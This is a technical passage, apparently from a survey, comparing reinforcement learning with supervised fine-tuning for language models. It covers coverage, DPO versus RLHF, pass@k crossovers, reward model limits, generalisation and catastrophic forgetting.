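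RL trains on the prefixes that the current model generates, so it covers nearly all the states the model reaches from the training prompts. This coverage lasts only if the model keeps sampling, because new mistakes can appear as old ones disappear. More rollouts from the training prompts don't extend coverage to other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish between reaching a prefix and having a useful next token available there. A model may make the error "17 × 20 = 360" in half its rollouts, but if it never goes on to correct the error, RL has no correction to reward.

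### Scored failures

Supervised training raises the probability of each demonstrated token, which lowers the probability of every alternative, including correct ones. When text the model wrote leads to a bad result and is scored as a failure, RL lowers the probability of that text.

When RL penalises a wrong answer, the model's existing probabilities determine which other answers become more likely. For example, a model might give the next token after "17 × 20 =" a probability of 0.5 for 360, 0.4 for 340 and 0.1 for 350. A gradient step that penalises 360 also raises the underlying scores of the other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, and ignoring effects on other prefixes, the probabilities become about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. Most of the freed probability goes to 340 because the model already favoured it over 350. If 340 had started at 0.001, most of it would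 have gone to 350.

*AGPO* (2026) describes an analysis by Zhu and colleagues that splits RL with verifiable rewards into two parts, reinforcing successes and penalising failures. Putting more weight on the penalties can improve a model's chance of finding a right answer over many attempts, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

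### Can sampling create information about human preferences?

Labels from a reward model look like free data, which invites an objection from information theory. Write $H$ for what people prefer, $D$ for the comparisons they made, $\hat r$ for the reward model and $S$ for the scored rollouts. Taking the pretrained model as given, the developer computes $\hat r$ from $D$ and $S$ from $\hat r$, with no further input from people. The data-processing inequality then gives

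$$I(H;S)\;\le\;I(H;\hat r)\;\le\;I(H;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on why RL helps in fine-tuning, puts the objection plainly: fitting a reward model can only lose information about preferences, and sampling cannot create any. DPO trains on $D$ directly, so it should do at least as well as RLHF.

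The same paper proves that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same solutions if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Yet online training did better in the paper's experiments.

The inequality is correct, but it limits information, not computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding that move still takes a search. In RLHF, the best policy has a known formula, which DPO starts from. Turning the formula into probabilities requires a sum over all responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens. Sampling is a practical way to find the ones that score well. In the experiments of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair for DPO. These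 pairs needed no new human judgments and came from what the model was likely to write.

Sampling also provides information about the model rather than $H$. Rollouts show which mistakes the current model makes. Human comparisons cannot show this if people made them months earlier on text from another model.

An answer key has the same limit as a set of comparisons. Checking sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 against the key adds no information about the product beyond what the key contains, though it helps the model find a way to reach the answer. Scoring adds new information when it draws on something outside the stored data, such as a laboratory measurement, a live website or a person who labels new rollouts.

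### Response coverage

Sampling can find good responses only if the model gives them enough probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. Let $\pi$ be a target distribution of good responses and $\hat\pi$ the model that does the sampling. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

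This measure is the share of good responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target does, so a large value is bad despite the name. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest task-specific reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the share determines, up to constants, how far this method falls short of the target. They also note that researchers believe RL methods such as GRPO need some form of coverage, but understand this less well.

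Pretraining teams usually track cross-entropy instead. Apart from a constant that depends only on the data, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. This average can be low even when the ratio is very large for a small share of responses. In the example below, each prompt has one correct solution, which the target always produces.

| | Model A | Model B |
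|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 1/10 on 90% of prompts, 1/1,000 on 8%, 1/1,000,000 on 2% | 1/2 on 85% of prompts, 1/1,000,000 on 15% |
| KL divergence from the target | 2.90 | 2.66 |
| Prompts solved on one attempt | 9% | 43% |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{10{,}000}$ | 2% | 15% |
| Prompts solved within 10,000 attempts | 98% | 85% |

Model B has the lower cross-entropy and gives far better first answers. But in an RL run with 10,000 attempts per prompt, model A would produce something to reward on nearly every prompt, while model B would produce almost nothing to reward on 15% of them.

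Chen, Huang and colleagues observed this in practice when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-$N$ success about equally well for small $N$, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large $N$.

Length makes cross-entropy still less useful. The KL divergence of a whole response generally grows with the number of tokens, and the standard bound,

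$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\log (N/e)},$$

then implies that the number of samples needed could grow exponentially with length. In the graph task it did not. KL grew in proportion to length, and coverage hardly changed.

According to the coverage principle, next-token training improves coverage even when cross-entropy stays high, because each training response that the model makes $N$ times too unlikely adds about $\log N to the loss. A model that minimises the loss therefore can't have many such responses, though the few it has may still make the cross-entropy very high. If one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind that the training set happens to lack, the fitted model may give that kind a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile worsens by only 0.001.

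The theorem assumes that the model can represent the data distribution, which is also a problematic assumption in the theory of imitation. It is also about coverage of the pretraining data, so it helps with a later task only if those data contain good responses to it. If 10% of the relevant text is correct, the guarantee is about ten times weaker for the task than for the text as a whole.

### Why offline preference training needs wider coverage

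DPO learns from stored pairs and never samples. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask what the pairs must cover for this to be safe. They assume that the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ wrote the responses, and they compare two conditions. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

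For any response, there is a policy that always writes it, so global coverage requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage sets the same kind of limit, $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference model (the KL divergence averaged over the policy's own samples) is at most $\varepsilon$.

DPO provably needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. For example, if there are three possible responses and the reference model writes only $y_1$ and $y_2$, the labelled pairs never contain $y_3$. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the reward of a response. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training leaves this reward 0.05 too low for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. But both probabilities are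 now $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of what they should be, and the missing 39% goes to $y_3$.

RLHF would detect this. A policy that writes $y_3$ produces rollouts containing $y_3$, and the KL penalty charges heavily for them because the reference model never writes that response. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the reverse KL cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. With average squared errors of $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ on the reference model's responses, the two guarantees are

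$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}},\qquad J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}},\quad \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the best policy and $J$ is the expected reward under people's true preferences minus the KL penalty. A language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite but extremely large. Song and colleagues warn that $C_\varepsilon$ can also be very large, which would make the guarantee for RLHF weak.

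This result differs from the theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, under which RLHF and DPO reach the same solutions whatever the data cover, because the two make different assumptions about the reward model. If the reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score, RLHF would fail just as DPO does, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The difference they find between the methods depends on limiting the scores, which developers do in practice by clipping or normalising rewards.

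Song and colleagues tested the idea with HyPO, a hybrid method that trains on the usual DPO pairs and also has the model write fresh responses. It uses these responses only to compute the KL penalty, without scoring them. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO gave a reverse KL of 27, compared with 45 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred the HyPO model's summaries to human-written ones 46% of the time, compared with 42% for DPO. Unlabelled rollouts can therefore be useful just for keeping a policy within the range of its data.

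Moving outside the range of the data is not always harmful. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. Song and colleagues give an example in which this is desirable, because the stored responses are all mediocre and the model generalises correctly to a better one outside the data. If the model doesn't generalise correctly, the probability may instead go to a worse response.

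### How far the reward model's scores can be trusted

The reward model's coverage is also limited. It can score any response, but it learned from comparisons of responses from particular models, and it is accurate only on average over responses like those. Suppose it overrates one type of response by 3 points, and one response in 1,000 is of that type. This adds only 0.009 to its average squared error, so a test on ordinary responses would hardly show it. RL then makes the overrated type more common. Once half of all rollouts are of that type, the same mistake adds 4.5 to the average squared error.

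The penalty strength $\beta$ determines how easily this happens. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points while scoring all other responses equally. The ideal policy multiplies the response's probability relative to the others by $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, that is a factor of about 7, and the response remains very rare. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 485 million, and the policy writes almost nothing else. A weak penalty lets RL search well beyond the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful.

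Developers can extend the range of responses on which the reward model is reliable by collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and refitting the reward model. This is the only step in the loop that adds new information about human preferences. A verifiable reward isn't limited in this way, since checking the final answer works equally well on text from any source. But because only the answer is checked, a lucky guess or a wrong argument that reaches the correct answer is also rewarded.

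### What the starting model never writes

RL has nothing to reinforce if no rollout succeeds. When a correct response has a probability of 1 in 100, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one success. That chance falls to 1.6% at 1 in 1,000 and to 0.0016% at 1 in a million. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that methods of this family make no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. In practice, training on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones, so experiments are needed to determine whether RL widens what a model can do.

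*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a long dispute over the question in its title. The paper used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, so $p=0.01$ gives a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Because the metric requires an automatic check, the whole dispute concerns verifiable rewards.

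Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

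Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it had found at least one valid argument for 24 out of 25. They also sampled solutions to two competition problems from an RL-trained model and found that the base model gave these solutions relatively high probability. They concluded that RL had made existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, beat its base model at every $k$, so in their results imitating outside text widened response coverage.

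*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result, in which RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but reduced its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. However, sampling noise and limits on response length can make such gaps misleading.

### Are the crossovers real?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public RL-trained models and required statistical evidence of both an early gain and a later loss. At the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one model narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. The token limit was a serious confound because the grader counted unfinished attempts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts and its RL-trained version in 12.2%.

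Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems and raised the token limit to about 32,000. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, starting between 11 and 63 attempts, but two with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss. In another, controlled experiment, Yang trained one base model with four variants of GRPO and, separately, with SFT. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while the SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

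After RL, the model improved on hard problems on average, but not on every one. The base model had solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. The late losses came from the 2–3% of previously solvable problems on which the model had settled on one wrong answer. On most of these, it still failed when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning. RL had trained the model on its own prefixes, but on these problems it had also taught the model to abandon correct reasoning.

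*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains such losses with a theoretical model in which a policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies with the same probabilities for every problem. Suppose algebra solves 70% of problems, geometry solves the other 30%, and the policy picks each strategy half the time, so its pass@1 is 50%. RL favours algebra because algebra succeeds more often. If the policy moves to 90% algebra, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 90% because the policy now rarely tries geometry. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

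The theorem leaves out two things a language model can do. It can learn to recognise which problems need geometry, and Liu shows that the loss disappears when each problem has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient. It may also acquire a strategy outside the original set.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. One success in eight rollouts suggests that $p$ is about 1/8 for that problem, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it does concentrate the model's probability on fewer solutions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

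They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. This shows that a model can learn from scored failures. Under ordinary GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these rollouts, because all the rollouts in each group had the same reward.

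### Adding outside text or tools

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL alone mostly reweights responses the model already samples, while distillation and search change which responses are available. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined RL with a small amount of distillation. Each of three rounds identified problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base model, whereas RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. A few demonstrations can evidently help RL learn from problems that previously gave it no reward.

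Tools are another source of outside text, because a search result adds tokens that the model could not have written itself. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using the same 200 problems for SFT and for RL with a verifiable reward. They then tested each version on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt, the RL version solved 81, the base model 77 and the SFT version 73.

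Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarges what agents can do, but the evidence for this is weak. The RL version solved five problems that the base model could not and failed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage over SFT is more convincing, because it solved nine problems that the SFT version could not and failed only one that the SFT version solved.

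### Starting RL during pretraining

If RL depends on what the starting model can already write, its results should change with the amount of pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saving copies along the way. Each copy was then trained with SFT, GRPO with a verifiable reward, or SFT followed by GRPO.

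After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions. RL alone also raised pass@32, but when RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those solutions instead of discovering others.

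This doesn't settle the dispute. A very weak model has a lot of room to improve, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover, since Yang's GRPO runs fell behind only at about 200 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL, so earlier SFT can't be the only cause of crossovers.

The earliest results also varied with the random seed. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), an earlier web version of the study, reports that between 4 and 10 billion tokens some seeds brought large gains and others almost none, even though both earned similar rewards in training. The published figures show the best of four seeds for the earlier copies.

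On MATH, a set of competition-level problems, RL alone improved on the base model but did not match SFT. A larger model with 4 billion parameters started higher but gained no more from RL than the small one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining helped much more, and RL alone then matched SFT. Across all these models, a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher one afterwards, as expected from the work on coverage.

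The number and variety of demonstrations also mattered. The comparison above gave SFT one solution per problem. When trained on all of the dataset's roughly 23 solutions per problem, SFT alone beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32. Adding rollouts did not have a similar effect in the web version's experiments, where 64 rollouts per question led to about the same peak accuracy as five.

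## Why does RL often beat supervised training on the same data?

RL and supervised training are hard to compare fairly because they usually learn from different data. Preference data allow a fairer test, because RLHF and DPO can start from the same SFT model and learn from the same human comparisons. RLHF usually produces the better model, despite a theorem that the two should reach the same solutions.

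### Why RLHF and DPO should tie

Gokul Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start from the fact that a policy can also serve as a reward model. The score of a response is then its log-probability,

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into predicted preferences. Leaving out the reference model, DPO picks the policy whose predictions best fit the comparisons. RLHF fits a separate reward model $\hat r$, then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$.

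Now suppose the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability under some policy $\hat\pi$, which is the one DPO would pick, and the RL step simply undoes the logarithm:

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

For example, if there are only two possible responses and people prefer the first three times out of four, the reward model learns scores that differ by $\log 3$. RL turns this difference into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. DPO reaches the same probabilities directly, by making the first response three times as likely as the second.

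Besides exact optimisation, the version with a reference model requires that the network can represent the best of all possible policies.

### A controlled test on summaries

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the tie holds in practice. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Offline training applied the DPO loss to the human comparisons. Online training applied the same loss with the same settings to pairs of summaries that the policy had just written and a learned reward model had ranked. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. The figures are the percentages of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

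| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| SFT, then two passes of offline DPO | 52.2 | not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the smaller model, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the same number of gradient steps. Following offline DPO with online DPO beat a second offline pass by 7.1 points, also with equal steps. The GPT-4o judge doesn't explain the gap, since online training also did better when Swamy and colleagues measured the training objective itself.

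This is a limited form of online training because the model wrote all its summaries before each training run. PPO and GRPO instead keep sampling as the policy changes.

### Four explanations that fall short

RL may do better because text from the current model is more useful to learn from. This doesn't explain what the new text contributes, since the reward model's labels add no human judgments.

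Song and colleagues' work on coverage suggests that DPO fails to stop the policy from drifting towards responses outside its data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, because adding the missing KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, and SimPO, a related method with no reference model, also performs well. They add that all their runs used the same regularisation. This argument is weaker, because Song and colleagues argue that DPO's penalty works only on responses the data cover.

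Extra samples might also make the best policy easier to find, even if the original data already determine it, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts. The smaller model's win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%, and the larger model's from 60.8% to 61.2%.

Finally, reward models might make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online training after offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

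### Judging a summary may be simpler than writing one

A standard reward model consistently predicted held-out preferences better than a policy used as a reward model, although both started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. It was also better at picking the best of up to 25 new summaries. This could explain why online training does better, but it doesn't explain why the standard reward model learns more from the same data.

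Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking is often simpler than generating. To judge routes through a maze, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the same comparisons may be enough to learn the reward but not the policy.

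RLHF first learns a simple reward from the comparisons, then uses RL to find a policy that scores well on it. This excludes policies that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same result if it searched only among policies optimal for simple rewards. However, they know of no practical way to impose that restriction except to fit a reward model and then run RL.

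The theorem's equivalence between rewards and policies hides a difference in difficulty. Turning a policy into a reward takes only a logarithm. Turning a reward into a policy requires, for every prefix $s$ and next token $a$,

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }(s,a)}e^{r(y)},$$

which adds up the rewards of all the ways in which the response could continue. The policy's next-token probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. A policy trained by DPO must learn these sums from the comparisons, while a reward model only has to score the finished summary.

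Summarisation seems to fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at choosing among several summaries as those of the same size, and larger reward models did no better. A larger policy, however, wrote better summaries.

### Two cases where the advantage disappears

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

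The first experiment used two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o supplied the preferences. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and online training raised it only to 23.2%. On full-length summaries, online training had added 9.6 points.

They then rewarded summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model isn't given. Judging summaries accurately would require having every reference summary, and a model that had them could copy them. Offline DPO scored 0.354, further online training scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

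Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the stored pairs cover them better, and the gap should also shrink under Song and colleagues' account. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries and may have ranked new summaries poorly. If so, online training would not help, whatever the source of its usual advantage.

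The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with enough data, because the comparisons would eventually determine the policy directly. When Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the full dataset was still too small. That may be true, but the prediction remains untested.

The experiments also provide little evidence about recovery from errors. Swamy and colleagues set that explanation aside because a language model cannot delete tokens, and a short summary leaves little room for later corrections.

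### When the data contain few good solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on verifiable rewards. Its main example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most of the training texts give the answer immediately, which is very hard to learn, but a few work through the bits one at a time, which is easy to learn.

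Next-token training reproduces this mixture. The model occasionally gives a worked solution, and is right when it does, but it usually guesses immediately. RL makes worked solutions more common because they succeed more often.

Suppose worked solutions are always right, immediate answers are right half the time, and after each round of training the model produces the two in the proportions found among its correct responses. Each round then raises the share of worked solutions from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. A share of 1% grows to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that next-token training followed by RL learns parity efficiently unless the share of worked solutions is exponentially small in the number of bits.

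On this account, RL often does better because next-token training treats good and bad examples alike. If developers could identify the good examples, such as worked solutions, before training, they could train on those alone and would gain much less from RL.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Researchers have also studied which method copes better when the task changes after training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either PPO, using a verifiable reward, or more SFT, with the same amount of computation for each.

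One task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through real streets, with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance by training on black cards and testing on red ones, and by training in New York and testing in other cities.

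| Change at test time | Before further training | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New direction words, scenes as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, scenes as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

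The figures for new direction words measure how many steps were correct. In every test, RL improved the starting model and more SFT made it worse.

The RL procedure also let the model practice recovering from errors. After a wrong answer, a checking program sent back a message, and the model tried again with its earlier attempts still in the prompt. On the text version of the card game, RL with up to ten attempts improved performance under the new rules by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for a single attempt. Learning to correct errors may account for much of the gain, but the model also had more attempts at test time, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

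RL also depended on the SFT before it. Without SFT, the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not score, and every RL run failed. When SFT went on too long, RL could not restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

### Better demonstrations narrow the gap

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT failed in such tests mainly because the training instructions never changed. They ran experiments on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of the original puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands.

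When the model was then shown prompts with the new names but its moves were still scored by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time. Evidently it could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never varied during training.

Lin and colleagues varied the instructions in the SFT data, so that the model had to read them, and added written reasoning before each answer. The RL model received a brief round of SFT before RL. The table gives the percentage of problems the Qwen models solved.

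| Training | Original Sokoban | Commands renamed at random | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, new face values | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 100 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 90 | 55 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

Varying the instructions solved the problem of renamed commands, and written reasoning helped with harder problems. SFT with both changes beat RL on every test shown here. With a Llama model, RL did better only on the five-card game, by 37% to 23%. However, the RL baseline was weak in places: the RL-trained Llama model solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles.

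The amount of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they reproduced the usual finding that the model had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. Performance on several other subjects fell at first, but with more training it recovered and rose above the starting level.

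After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Repetition was important, because with the same number of training steps, accuracy on a set of competition problems was 61.7% after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000.

Ren and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the data and the model. A dataset of lower-quality solutions reduced the score on the programming test to 20.4%. Small models given good solutions tended to copy the solutions' length without reasoning much better. Long worked solutions made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

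In both studies, the best demonstrations came from models that had already been trained with RL. Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model with RL on each task, sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones. Ren and colleagues took their solutions from the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B, which Qwen's developers had trained partly with RL. These results show that SFT can pass on much of what RL produces, but not that human-written demonstrations would work as well or that a developer could have skipped RL altogether.

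Other replies change which examples SFT uses or how much each token counts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training data of models that handle both images and text. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, instead trace the problem to the loss. The gradient of the SFT loss can be written as if it came from the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y^\star\}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

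SFT can be read as RL with a reward for reproducing the demonstration exactly, divided by the model's probability of doing so. The effective reward is therefore larger for demonstrations to which the model assigns a lower probability. Wu and colleagues cancel the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as in ordinary SFT. They report better results than ordinary SFT on mathematics and programming. However, the model probably learns slowly from low-probability tokens, and these may be the ones it most needs to learn.

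### Why RL forgets less

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already has, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. To avoid depending on one choice of settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities.

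Models trained with RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss on older ones, such as general knowledge and programming. Models trained with SFT performed similarly on the new tasks but lost much more on the older ones, especially after training on mathematics.

What predicted forgetting was how far the model's responses had moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance on prompts from the new task alone:

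$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), regardless of training method. Measures based on changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

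RL tends to keep this distance small because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 correctly half the time. It writes "408" in 30% of its responses, "The answer is 408" in 19.9% and "four hundred and eight" in 0.1%. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 60%, 39.8% and 0.2%. Among all policies that are always right, this one is closest to the starting model, at a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the demonstrations always say "four hundred and eight", SFT pulls the model towards a policy that is no more accurate but is at a distance of $\log 1000$, or 6.9.

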